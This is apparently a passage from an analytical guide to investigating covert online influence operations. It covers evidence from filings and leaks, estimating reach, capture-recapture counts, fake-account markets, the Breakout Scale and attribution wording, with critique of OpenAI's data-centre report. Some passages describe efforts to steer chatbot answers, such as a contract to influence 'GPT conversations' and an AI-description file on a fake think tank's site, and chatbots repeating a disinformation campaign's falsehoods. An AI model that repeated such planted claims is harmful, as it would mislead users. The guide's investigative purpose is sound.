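These filings exposed the Hanover Institute, a supposed American think tank. YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan* (2026) reports that Israel paid a company called Piro to run the institute, which published 124 largely AI-written reports in nine days. The founder of Res, a company that helps businesses get cited by chatbots, registered as Piro's subcontractor on the Israeli account.

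The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* reports that the institute's website initially carried a file meant to describe the site to AI systems, but the file described Res instead. Someone later replaced the file, and Res no longer appears anywhere on the site, but the Guardian had saved a copy. The file connects Res with the website, and the registration connects Res with Israel through Piro, so the two are more convincing together than either would be alone.

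Filings can also show whether a company works for its client directly or with an agency. Clock Tower X, which belongs to Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, disclosed that it was working for Israel with Havas Media Network, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Sniper Advertising's filing names Israel's foreign minister, with no agency in between. YAC News reports that the work Israel hired Clock Tower X for included "GPT framing results on GPT conversations", an apparent plan to influence chatbots' answers. Clock Tower X's filing is good evidence of who the client was and what was planned, but it doesn't show whether the plan worked.

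Few of the other cases would leave such a record. The law depends on people registering, and a contractor who invents journalists may not do so. It also doesn't cover an American company that pays for sockpuppets to influence Congress, since the client isn't foreign, or a French agency working in France for a Congolese customer. Criminal cases, such as the one against the two RT employees, can fill some of these gaps because prosecutors can demand bank records.

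Leaks can reveal many clients at once. Forbidden Stories spent six months examining documents from Eliminalia, a company that cleans up its customers' reputations online. The documents included contracts, confidential emails and clients' names, and gave a much fuller picture than earlier reporting, which had identified only some customers. A name on a client list shows that someone was a customer, but an investigator needs a contract, an invoice or an email describing the work to connect that customer with a particular campaign. When Eliminalia's lawyers complained that a week was too short to answer the reporters' questions, Forbidden Stories gave the company another week but heard nothing more.

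Undercover reporters can find out what a contractor offers, but not necessarily who has bought it. In 2022, three journalists approached an Israeli group known as "Team Jorge". They posed as intermediaries for a client who wanted to delay an election in Chad. According to OCCRP, an international network of investigative journalists, they spoke with the group several times and met it in Israel that December, but never bought any services. A contractor talking to a potential customer has a reason to exaggerate, so anything it says about previous clients needs to be confirmed by a contract, a payment or the clients themselves.

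## Estimating how large the activity is and whom it reaches

A campaign may be called "massive" in a headline because it has many accounts, many posts or a large audience, and other headlines give the number of campaigns. Outsiders can rarely measure all four, because usually only the platform knows who saw what. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used Meta's data on 49 networks that targeted Americans between June 2020 and February 2021. Meta had classed 13 as attempts to manipulate public debate and 36 as businesses using politics to make money.

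| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with accounts | 49 | 24 |
| Accounts | 4,101 | 613 |
| Posts by those accounts | 81,729 | 16,854 |
| Views of the posts and of reshares | 175 million | 70 million |
| Adult US users who saw at least one | 36.8 million | 3.0 million |

The number of accounts in a network is a poor predictor of how many people it reaches. A group in Kosovo hijacked a comedy page, added six fake accounts and reached about 10.5 million Facebook users. A network that Meta attributed to Russian military intelligence reached fewer than 2,000. Three networks, including the Kosovo group and Rally Forge, reached nearly 80% of the Facebook users who saw any of this material.

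View counts are also hard to convert into audience sizes, because views per person differ by platform. Facebook users who saw the networks' content saw it 4.76 times on average, compared with 23.4 times on Instagram. Dividing Instagram's 70 million views by the Facebook average would give an audience of nearly 15 million, about five times too many. Facebook also counted a view whenever a post was on screen for more than a quarter of a second, so many of the people counted may not have read any of the post.

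Adding up the audiences of several networks counts some people twice. The political networks reached 15.3 million Facebook users and the money-making ones reached 27.7 million, which adds up to 43 million. Counting each user once gives 36.8 million, so about 6.2 million people had seen both kinds.

Even counting campaigns involves judgement. OpenAI decided that the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts and those complaining about stolen ChatGPT data were probably one network, but a more cautious investigator would have counted two. A contractor can also use the same accounts for several clients, as the Malaysian platform could with its roughly 1,000 accounts.

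### What takedown counts leave out

If a platform removes 5,000 accounts for belonging to covert campaigns and makes few mistakes, at least roughly 5,000 such accounts existed. The platform may have missed many more, and it may not announce everything it finds. Meta discloses its takedowns of political networks but often not those of for-profit ones, so a reader of its public announcements might have known about only 13 of the 49 networks.

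The audience figures are also lower bounds. Appel and colleagues covered eight months and only adults, and Meta had not kept all the data. The figures exclude comments, which matters for Rally Forge because its teenagers mostly commented on news stories. The firm's 13.4 million viewers saw its posts or other people's reshares of them, and nobody knows how many more saw only the comments.

Takedown counts also depend on how hard a platform looks for fake accounts. NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence regularly buys fake likes and comments to see how platforms respond, so it has a list of accounts it knows are fake. In the centre's 2024 test, the Russian social network VKontakte removed 2% of these accounts. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports that VKontakte removed 96% a year later.

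Suppose VKontakte had 10,000 fake accounts in both years, and removed 2% of them in the first and 96% in the second. Its takedown count would have jumped from 200 to 9,600 with no change in the number of fake accounts. Conversely, a platform that dismisses half its investigators will probably report fewer campaigns. AI developers' counts also depend on staffing. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine influence operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and a larger team might have found more.

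A single takedown can also make up most of the accounts in a total. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, mention that X took down a network of 200,000 accounts, more than 40 times as many as all 49 networks in Meta's data combined. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, warns against being impressed by such numbers. She recalls that a supposedly ominous campaign, with headlines about 200,000 Chinese accounts, could turn out to have spent months "yelling into the void".

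### Estimating what nobody has found

Comparing two incomplete lists can give an idea of how much both have missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging and releasing them, and later catching a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have tags, the first catch probably contained about a fifth of the fish in the lake.

*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) sets out the calculation, known as capture-recapture. If the samples contain n₁ and n₂ members of a population of size N, and n₁₂ members are in both, then:

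n₁ ÷ N ≈ n₁₂ ÷ n₂, so N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ n₁₂

Suppose a newspaper finds 400 of a campaign's accounts, a university finds 200, and 40 are on both lists. The newspaper found 40 of the university's 200 accounts, or 20%. If it also found 20% of the whole campaign, the campaign would have 400 ÷ 0.20 = 2,000 accounts. The two lists contain 560 different accounts, so both would have missed the other 1,440.

Chance alone makes this estimate rough. If the campaign really had 2,000 accounts, the overlap would be between 30 and 50 about 95% of the time. An overlap of 30 would give an estimate of 2,667 accounts, and an overlap of 50 would give 1,600.

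A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes every account is equally likely to be caught. In a real campaign, some accounts copy and paste their posts while others are careful, and both investigators will tend to find the careless ones. Suppose the campaign's 2,000 accounts divide like this:

| | Careless accounts | Careful accounts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the campaign | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
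| Found by the newspaper | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Found by the university | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Expected on both lists | 90 | 3 | 93 |

The lists are as long as before, but the overlap is now 93, so the estimate falls to 400 × 200 ÷ 93 = 860, less than half the true number. Estimating the careless and careful accounts separately would help if the investigators could tell them apart. But the overlap among careful accounts is only three, which is too small to rely on, since one more or fewer would change the estimate for those accounts by hundreds.

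Watching different platforms causes the opposite error. Suppose the campaign has 1,000 accounts on X and 1,000 on Facebook. The newspaper looks only at X and finds 400. The university finds 190 on Facebook and 10 on X. About four of those 10 will also be on the newspaper's list, so the estimate is 400 × 200 ÷ 4 = 20,000, ten times the true total of 2,000. If the university had looked only at Facebook, the lists would not have overlapped and this method could not have produced an estimate.

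The two investigations must also be independent. If the newspaper sends the university some of the accounts it found as leads, the overlap grows and the estimate shrinks. AI companies and platforms often share leads in this way. *Studying Fake News via Network Analysis* (2018) uses the same calculation to estimate how many people a false story reached. It warns that two methods of tracing the story may not be independent, because social media data is interconnected.

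A detector that researchers develop by checking it against a platform's takedowns still depends on what the platform found. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024), for example, judges its method by how well it finds accounts that Twitter had already identified, so a large overlap between the method's results and Twitter's would not show that few accounts remain undetected.

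Two more problems inflate the estimate. First, platforms usually delete the accounts they catch, whereas biologists release the fish they tag. If the university starts looking after the platform has acted on the newspaper's list, it can't find those accounts, and the overlap shrinks. Second, the lists may include innocent people's accounts. If 100 of the newspaper's 400 accounts belong to innocent people, and none of these are on the university's list, the correct calculation is 300 × 200 ÷ 40 = 1,500.

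Some of these errors raise the estimate and others lower it, so 2,000 is neither a minimum nor a maximum. An investigator who publishes such a figure should say how each team compiled its list and whether the two teams were in contact.

### The price of a fake account

Another approach is to study the market that supplies campaigns with accounts. Many platforms send a code to a phone number before they let someone open an account, and vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell access to those codes. Researchers at the University of Cambridge track the daily price of this access for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries (*Mapping the online manipulation economy*, *Science*, 2025).

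The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes a price index for verification codes. The researchers identified 17 vendors, focused on the ten with the most web traffic and used four at any one time to calculate prices. In the year to July 2025, a code cost an average of $4.93 with a Japanese number, $0.26 with an American one and $0.08 with a Russian one. WhatsApp and Telegram were among the expensive platforms, with worldwide averages of $1.02 and $0.89, while a code for Instagram or X cost about $0.10.

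The researchers then looked at 61 national elections between summer 2024 and summer 2025, examining prices and availability for eight large platforms in each country during the 30 days before the vote. Prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. They found no link with elections for platforms such as Facebook and Instagram.

Their explanation is that WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to visible phone numbers. A campaign aimed at Brazilians therefore needs Brazilian numbers, and buying them pushes up the local price. On Facebook, the same campaign could use an account registered in Russia without most people noticing. This fits the results well, but it would be more persuasive if someone had proposed it before seeing the prices.

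A price rise is still only indirect evidence of influence operations. Scammers buy from the same vendors, and they may be busier when people are expecting messages from strangers about an election. Prices can also rise because supply falls. In September 2025, vendors suspended Russian verifications because a new law banned registering accounts for other people, and a similar crackdown before an election would raise prices even if demand stayed the same. Sales data would help, since extra demand should increase the number of codes sold while a shortage should reduce it. The index records prices and vendors' listed stock, but stock could fall because customers bought more or because vendors had less to sell.

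We can't tell from the size of the price rise how many accounts anyone bought. A small order could raise the price by 15% if vendors have few local numbers, while a very large order might hardly affect it in a country with plenty. Some purchases also don't produce an account. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one big provider and over 90% with another.

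Campaigns may have used Facebook even though there was no rise there. If they can use accounts from anywhere, their purchases are spread across the world market and mixed with everyone else's. Anton Dek, who co-led the research, also said that state-level operators are hard to see in this market because they often have their own closed infrastructure. He suspects they outsource some of the work to smaller vendors.

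### Buying engagement to see what happens

StratCom's experiment tests a later stage of the same market. In the autumn of 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues registered 28 fake accounts, published 126 non-political posts on seven platforms and paid ten providers to make the posts look popular. They reported spending €252, for which they received 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views, and identified 30,011 accounts that had delivered them. They then checked how much of this activity the platforms removed.

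| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still there after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

The study gives two different figures for TikTok's remaining engagement. It also reports that platforms removed an average of 50.4% of the fake accounts, which is the unweighted average of the seven percentages in the table. The share of all 30,011 accounts removed may differ, because it depends on how many were on each platform.

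A takedown count can mislead. VKontakte, for example, removed nearly all the accounts but left most of their likes and comments in place, so a post would still have looked popular. User reports were less effective than the platforms' own detection. When StratCom reported a sample of the accounts five weeks after the purchase, no platform removed more than a quarter of that sample.

StratCom's purchases are good evidence that fake engagement is cheap and that much of it stays online. They don't show how much other customers buy, because StratCom observed only its own orders.

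The study also provides limited evidence about other customers, based on what else the purchased accounts had promoted. Most of it was cryptocurrency scams, advertising and other non-political material, but some accounts followed Indian politicians, shared criticism of Argentina's president or praised the Chinese military. This doesn't show that the politicians paid for the activity. A supporter might have placed the order, or the provider might have had its accounts follow well-known people to look normal.

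Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit also tried to follow StratCom's ten cryptocurrency payments. It could trace only four, because the other providers used payment services that mix many customers' money together. The four addresses gave a partial view of each provider's income:

| Provider | Period | Payments received | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "RU1", believed to be Russian | 26 months | 681 | $265,261 |
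| "UK2" | 28 months | 1,307 | $123,714 |
| "US1" | 30 months | 42 | $36,152 |
| "UK1" | 10 months | 77 | $7,808 |

These sums show that the providers had a steady income, but the sums don't measure the whole market. A provider can have many addresses, and the payments don't show what the customers ordered. RU1's income was much higher in 2024, when many countries held elections, and fell afterwards. Political customers might have stopped buying, or RU1 might have moved some of its business to a new address.

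### Public view and follower counts

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues calculated that €10 would buy 156,000 fake views on X. A post's view count is weak evidence of a real audience when its author has a reason to buy views. Follower counts have the same weakness. Tech Policy Press' *What a Growing Telegram Disinformation Network Reveals About the DSA* describes a German-language network whose channels each passed 10,000 subscribers almost overnight, which suggests that somebody had bought the subscribers. The network's total later fell from over 220,000 to under 100,000 within months. Fake subscribers may still attract real ones, since newcomers are likely to take a channel with 40,000 subscribers seriously.

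The case OpenAI called "Fish Food" shows how much reach can vary within one campaign. OpenAI matched tweets on six X accounts to one of the Rybar user's prompts. One tweet, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views. Another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57.

OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. That is plausible, since all six tweets came from the same model and the same request. But followers do not explain the whole difference, because the more successful account had about 700 times as many followers as the other and over 2,600 times as many views. Its tweet may have been more interesting, X may have recommended it to more people, or somebody may have bought some of the views. With only six tweets and no human-written ones for comparison, the case can't show whether AI text does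 better or worse than human text.

An average would be useless here because the top tweet alone would bring the average for the six to at least 25,000 views, more than 400 times what the least successful one received. An investigator should report the range and say which accounts produced the large numbers.

### What operators claim and what others can see

Operators often exaggerate their reach, and some cannot measure it accurately. The Malaysian platform's dashboards, for instance, counted views generated by its own fake accounts, so a politician checking them would have seen the numbers grow even if no voter had read the posts.

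The Chinese police-linked user who reported on "cyber special operations" described thousands of accounts, but the public traces of the campaign against Sanae Takaichi were small. When OpenAI checked, no video on one YouTube channel carrying the campaign's hashtag had more than four views. The most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views, and most posts on X and Pixiv had no reactions.

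OpenAI did not see everything, however. The user wrote in a progress report that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, and some of those may have done better. An operator had little reason to invent these removals, so this claim is more believable than a boast about success would be.

Views are also the wrong measure for some of this activity. The user claimed that thousands of complaints about one dissident, Hui Bo, had led X to restrict his account. OpenAI found that X had restricted the account and that accounts copying his name and picture appeared in searches instead, but it could not confirm that the complaints were the cause. If they were, the operation succeeded by reducing his audience, which its own view counts would not show.

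A campaign can put a lot of effort into looking credible and still find few readers. The International Burke Institute had papers, an index and a long list of supposed experts, but Brandt notes that its posts reached few people.

### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, who later led investigations at OpenAI, devised the Breakout Scale so that investigators could compare campaigns without knowing the operators' aims or having a platform's private data. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* defines six categories:

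| Category | How far the campaign has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media have amplified it |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people have amplified it |
| 6 | It has led to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

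Nimmo intended the scale as a guide to probable impact, but it records where a campaign's content spread, not how many people it reached. OpenAI put Fish Food at the top of Category 3 because its posts had spread across social media but no mainstream news outlet had picked them up. It put Trolling Stone at the low end of Category 4 because Argentine news sites had published some of its articles, although its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions. Trolling Stone has the higher rating even though a single Fish Food tweet may have reached more people than Trolling Stone's whole Facebook operation.

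That ranking is defensible because readers tend to trust a news site more than an unknown account, and other journalists may repeat what the site publishes. But Category 4 includes both an article on an obscure regional site and a front-page story in a national newspaper, so the investigator also needs to say which outlets published the material and how many people read them.

A single event can also put a campaign in one of the top categories. If the pro-Trump avatars on TikTok were an influence operation, they would qualify for Category 5 because Trump reposted one of their videos. A call for violence puts a campaign in Category 6 even if almost nobody reads it. This makes sense as a warning, but anyone comparing average ratings from year to year could mistake a few rare events for a general increase in reach.

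The scale is less useful for campaigns that don't try to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* cites an operation that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which fake personas built relationships with people and became part of their communities. A persona that spends six months gaining the trust of 50 local activists might influence them considerably and still be in Category 1. The paper proposes measuring integration into communities and private conversations with AI, as well as virality.

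It also proposes examining what AI models contain, because people may hear a campaign's claims from a chatbot without seeing its posts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* gives an example from the 2026 midterm elections. A Russia-linked fake video accused James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated some of the falsehoods. The video's view count would not include people who heard the falsehoods only from those tools. Only the companies can count those people, by searching their own records.

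### Whether these campaigns change opinions

A campaign has to reach people to change their minds, but reach alone is far from enough. The best-known study of a real campaign compared Twitter users who had seen more of Russia's 2016 operation with those who had seen less. According to *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), it found no discernible effect on their attitudes or behaviour. This result makes a large effect unlikely but can't rule out a small one, and it is weak evidence about campaigns on other platforms or with better material.

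Exposure to such networks is usually slight. Among people in Appel and colleagues' survey sample who saw any of the networks' content in the 41 days before the 2020 election, it made up an average of 0.3% of the political content they saw on Facebook. The share was 3% for someone at the 99th percentile.

Appel and colleagues also compared the views of survey participants who had and had not seen posts from two of the money-making networks. Those who had seen the posts were worse at telling true claims from false ones. But most of the associations between seeing the posts and people's views disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences that existed before the posts appeared. For example, older Republicans who distrusted the media were both more likely to click on one network's content and more likely to doubt the election result.

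They warn against concluding from this that the networks did or did not have an effect. Few participants had seen the posts, and the adjustment could not account for unmeasured differences. A randomised experiment would be more reliable. Meta had randomly given some users a feed without reshares, which reduced their exposure to the networks. But it also reduced their overall use of Facebook, and too few of them had seen the networks' content to separate the two effects.

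Researchers have found clearer effects from content that people follow by choice. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment during the 2024 US elections. Participants saw roughly 60 videos from five progressive-minded creators over five months, and their party preferences shifted more than they do with most well-studied campaign methods. The paper notes that about 140 political adverts on Facebook or Instagram had a negligible effect in 2020.

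The experiment is more relevant to paid influencers than to sockpuppets. A fan may watch the same creator for months, whereas the average Facebook user who saw the 2020 networks' content saw it fewer than five times in eight months. A campaign that hires popular creators buys their existing relationship with an audience. But the creators in the experiment spoke openly, so it doesn't show what happens when a secret client chooses the message. The audience might be just as easy to persuade, or it might notice that the creator has started to sound like an advert.

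AI conversations can also be persuasive. *The Persuasion Machine* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026) discusses research in which talking to an AI model shifted voters' preferences between candidates several times as much as traditional political adverts do. Adverts usually have very little effect, so the shift may still be modest. Scrolling past a one-line reply under a news story is different from having such a conversation, so these results have little relevance to most of the campaigns investigators have exposed. They are more relevant to agents that argue with people at length, as IntelEye's accounts may have done.

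A campaign may also aim to change what people discuss, whether or not they believe it. A Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 spread invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and researchers at Clemson University followed them from social media into Google searches. Jackson and Hendrix present the study as a measure of how well such campaigns change what people talk about. Searches are better evidence of attention than views are, because someone has to type them. But they don't show whether people believe a story, since someone may search for it to check it.

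Astroturfing may also distort people's idea of what others think, a question that Appel and colleagues say still needs research. Someone who reads 50 fake complaints about a data centre could keep the same view of it but wrongly conclude that most neighbours oppose it. A survey that asks only about the reader's own opinion would miss this.

### Simulated voters

Because real effects are hard to measure, some researchers build artificial audiences. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a social network of up to 100,000 agents, some working for an influence campaign and the rest playing ordinary citizens. Each citizen has numerical scores for attitudes such as trust in a source or support for a policy. When a citizen encounters a campaign post, a language model assesses the post, and a fixed rule then determines whether and how much the citizen's scores change.

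The researchers run the simulation again without the campaign and compare the two:

directional lift = movement towards the campaign's goal with the campaign − movement without it

In the simulation, the researchers choose the rule that turns exposure into a change of opinion. Suppose the rule raises a simulated citizen's support for a policy by 0.01 after each persuasive post, and 10,000 citizens each see five such posts. Average support rises by 0.05. If the researchers change the rule to 0.02, it rises by 0.10, even though the campaign's posts are the same. This design would be an excellent experiment with real people, because the researchers would have to measure how much the posts changed participants' opinions.

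The simulated effect therefore depends on an assumption about what an investigator is trying to find out. Olejnik and colleagues state that directional lift does not estimate real-world persuasion. The simulation is better suited to testing how a campaign spreads under different assumptions, such as whether a change to the feed would show its posts to fewer citizens. Those results also depend on how closely the simulated platform resembles a real one.

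The game "Capture the Narrative" put human players into a similar world. Over four weeks, 108 student teams from 18 Australian universities tried to swing a fictional presidential election (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026, *On Capturing the Narrative*). The voters were 4,000 AI citizens, each with a profile of 40 characteristics. Each team could run up to 40 bots, so bots could outnumber voters. The bots published 7,068,206 posts, about 60% of everything on the platform.

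After each interaction, a programmed rule with an element of chance determined whether a citizen's opinions changed. The scoring also did not isolate any one team's effect. When a citizen changed their mind, every team whose posts that citizen had read since the last update received credit, even if only one post, or none, had influenced the change. A team could therefore have raised its score just by getting more citizens to read its posts.

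The competition also gave points for likes and reposts, and most teams prioritised volume. The seven million posts are good evidence that students can produce a huge amount of material with AI when rewarded for it. Half of the participants who answered the later survey said that building a bot was easy. But the organisers had supplied a template and a way to control the accounts automatically, and the game had no team to find and remove the bots. Vassar and colleagues suggest adding one in future.

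## Stating an attribution and checking someone else's

Most people who read an attribution never see the evidence behind it, so they depend on how the investigators word it. A sound attribution includes the exact claim, how sure the investigators are, the evidence they can release, the alternatives they considered and what they still don't know.

An attribution has to be exact because "Russia did it" can mean several things. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels. The least specific places the operators in a country. The next connects them to an organisation, such as a foreign army, without showing that their work was government policy. With procurement contracts or similar evidence, an investigator may be able to conclude that the organisation acted for the government. At the most specific level, the investigator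 also knows which individuals did the work.

Smith and colleagues sort evidence into three types. Technical evidence includes domain records, IP addresses and payments. Behavioural evidence covers how the accounts act, and contextual evidence covers the content, its timing and who benefits. Each type can come from open sources, a company's private data or classified intelligence. Investigators who can't publish their data can at least name the types they used. Writing "we relied on private login data and public posting times" instead of "our investigation found" gives readers something to assess.

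Smith and colleagues describe a government's role by adapting a ten-step scale that Jason Healey devised for cyberattacks. The scale runs from states that prohibit an attack to states that carry it out with their own staff. In the middle, "state-shaped" means that outsiders control the campaign with some official support, while "state-coordinated" means that the government coordinates the outsiders and helps them. They concluded with high confidence that one Russian campaign about corruption fell between these two, and publishing that range was more honest than picking the more dramatic label.

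They also ask whether naming someone is fair. An analyst might name a Russian company behind a message but leave out a private citizen in the EU who repeats it.

### What "likely" and "high confidence" mean

US intelligence analysts follow a directive, *ICD 203*, that sets out standard terms for likelihood:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
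| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

A separate confidence level describes the quality of the evidence. In Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023), high confidence generally means the information is good or the question allows a solid judgment, though the judgment may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means the information is questionable or too fragmentary.

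How likely a claim is and how confident an analyst is in that estimate are separate judgments. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. The same analyst might think it likely that a ministry ordered a campaign, but have low confidence in that judgment because the only source is one former employee.

Even professionals confuse likelihood with confidence. NIU (2024), a paper from the US National Intelligence University, blames this partly on the directive, which never defined confidence levels. Smith and colleagues add to the confusion with a table that equates "likely" with "high confidence" and "even chance" with "moderate confidence". But their main advice is sound, that defining each grade matters more than which scale investigators choose. The British government, for example, uses "unlikely" for 25–35%, a much narrower range than the American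 one.

### OpenAI's report on data centres

OpenAI's June 2026 report on Chinese accounts criticising American data centres meets some of these standards. For the campaign it called "Data Center Bandwagon", it published the following:

| Element | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | The users were in China, in a social media team at a private company that worked for provincial governments |
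| Confidence | "Likely" for both the location and the employer, with no definition and no confidence level |
| Evidence | Descriptions of prompts and work reports, three hashtags, and sample posts and images |
| Alternatives | None |
| Unknowns | Why the users chose an American AI model |

OpenAI worded its claim carefully, but its headings less so. It wrote that the accounts "likely originated in China", then called them "A PRC-origin network" in a subheading (PRC is the People's Republic of China). The title uses "PRC-linked", which could describe a government agency or any resident of Shanghai. If OpenAI uses "likely" as US intelligence does, there is a 20–45% chance that the users did not work for such a company.

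It is also unclear how OpenAI rated the data centre campaign's reach. The report gives a Category 1 rating on the Breakout Scale in its section on the other campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", but OpenAI's separate page on the data centre campaign gives no rating. CyberScoop reported that the two campaigns received a 1 and a 2. The data centre campaign probably received the 2, because OpenAI says the campaign's posts appeared on several platforms. Either way, OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

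DFRLab (2024) published a checklist of 18 true-or-false statements for judging other people's attributions, with one point for each true statement. The first is that whoever makes the attribution has no direct financial interest in the outcome. OpenAI would not get that point. According to Fortune (2026), it planned to spend $50 billion on computing power that year, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded that "people hate data centers". OpenAI would also lose points for not releasing a full dataset and for using loaded language, such as "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". It would gain points for explaining the operators' methods, reporting how little engagement they got and admitting some limits.

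The checklist is more useful as a set of questions than as a score. It gives one point for relying on information that only the accuser could have and another for findings that outsiders can replicate from open sources, and an AI company working from its own logs will struggle to get both.

### The objections and OpenAI's reply

The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) called the timing "convenient" for OpenAI, which was pushing to build more data centres. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* argued that companies could treat foreign interference as a patriotic reason to ignore local opposition. TechSpot objected that the fake accounts had a point about electricity prices, which Bloomberg found had risen by up to 267% near data centres.

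OpenAI said it published the findings to help companies, governments and the public recognise such operations. It considered the campaign significant because it showed which arguments Chinese operators were trying out, though there was no sign that the campaign had changed public opinion. It also saw a precedent in the fake accounts that attacked the rare earths company Lynas in 2022 over a planned plant in Texas. Ben Nimmo, who wrote the report, told CyberScoop that people on both sides of the data centre debate held "reasonable" and sincere views, but he objected to foreigners covertly posing as Americans to shape the debate.

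That is a good reason to publish, even if what the accounts said about prices was true. OpenAI's stake still affects how far to trust each finding. A company that wanted to blame China for its critics would be tempted to exaggerate both the campaign's Chinese connection and its reach. OpenAI reported almost no reach, which makes that finding more credible. But the Chinese connection suits OpenAI, and outsiders can't read the prompts and work reports behind that finding.

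### How the claim grew in the retelling

Some headlines presented an attempt to join a debate as a cause of it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) opened more accurately than its headline, describing accounts that had "sought to stir up" opposition. SlashGear's headline, *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*, credited OpenAI with a claim it had not made, and the article itself reported that most of the posts got little or no engagement.

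OpenAI had not said that any government ordered these posts, but other writers tied the operators more closely to the Chinese state. *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* (Nickel, Khorram and Wendler, 2026) called them "China-backed operatives". *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, went further and called them "operators working on behalf of Beijing". Gizmodo, while criticising OpenAI, called them "state-backed Chinese hackers", though OpenAI had not accused them of hacking.

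Some press reports did not exaggerate. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) quoted Nimmo as saying, "The debate existed already." PC Gamer said in the headline of *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* that the operation had "achieved basically nothing".

The Washington Examiner opinion article *Foreign influence operations are fueling the anti-data center movement* also confuses cause in this way. It says foreign operations "have proven effective" and cites at least 142 activist groups in 24 states, but those groups would also exist if residents simply disliked the projects.

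In August, X announced that it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200, or one in a thousand, had posted about American AI and energy policy. Axios covered those 200 accounts under a headline about the whole country's mood, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). The article called the domestic opposition "very real" and cited a University of Pennsylvania survey in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points since the spring. The rise doesn't show that the accounts had any effect, because news about electricity bills and local projects could have produced it without them.

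Berrien, in *X Smashes Massive Chinese Bot Army Targeting American Energy, AI Supremacy*, led with the 200,000 accounts and placed the small group "at the center of the effort", although 99.9% of the accounts were outside it. He also wrote that X had dismantled the operation, and TechRadar reported the same in *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. Axios, however, reported that it was unclear what action, if any, X would take. According to DiResta, X noted that it suspends accounts that break its authenticity rules, but this policy does not show how many of these accounts it removed.

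X's announcement gives OpenAI's report some support, because both companies found suspected Chinese accounts posting about electricity prices, some of them with cartoons. But X's investigators may have started from OpenAI's report, since X's phrase about manipulating "a legitimate debate about American AI" also appears there. X is also no more neutral than OpenAI, because its owner, Elon Musk, has AI businesses that need data centres.

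### Other accusers and their interests

Lobby groups were blaming China before OpenAI published anything. In Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), pro-AI groups described a barrage of messages from what they believed were bots, but admitted they could not say precisely how many came from China or its proxies. Their examples included an X user in Poland, another in Africa and a Facebook page called "Indiana Life", which had 44,000 followers and was based in Bangladesh. The page's misleading name doesn't connect it with China. A similar page for Kansas, also based in Bangladesh, suggests that someone was producing local content for several states, perhaps for advertising money.

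Politicians then repeated the accusation. The House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on foreign campaigns against American AI. Its letter cited a report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a group that promotes cryptocurrency, but the report offered little direct evidence of a campaign. The letter was a request for evidence, not official confirmation. President Trump rejected the idea that China was behind the opposition to data centers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump denies China is funding data center opposition movement in US* (2026). He may have had diplomatic reasons, since he also praised a recent meeting with China.

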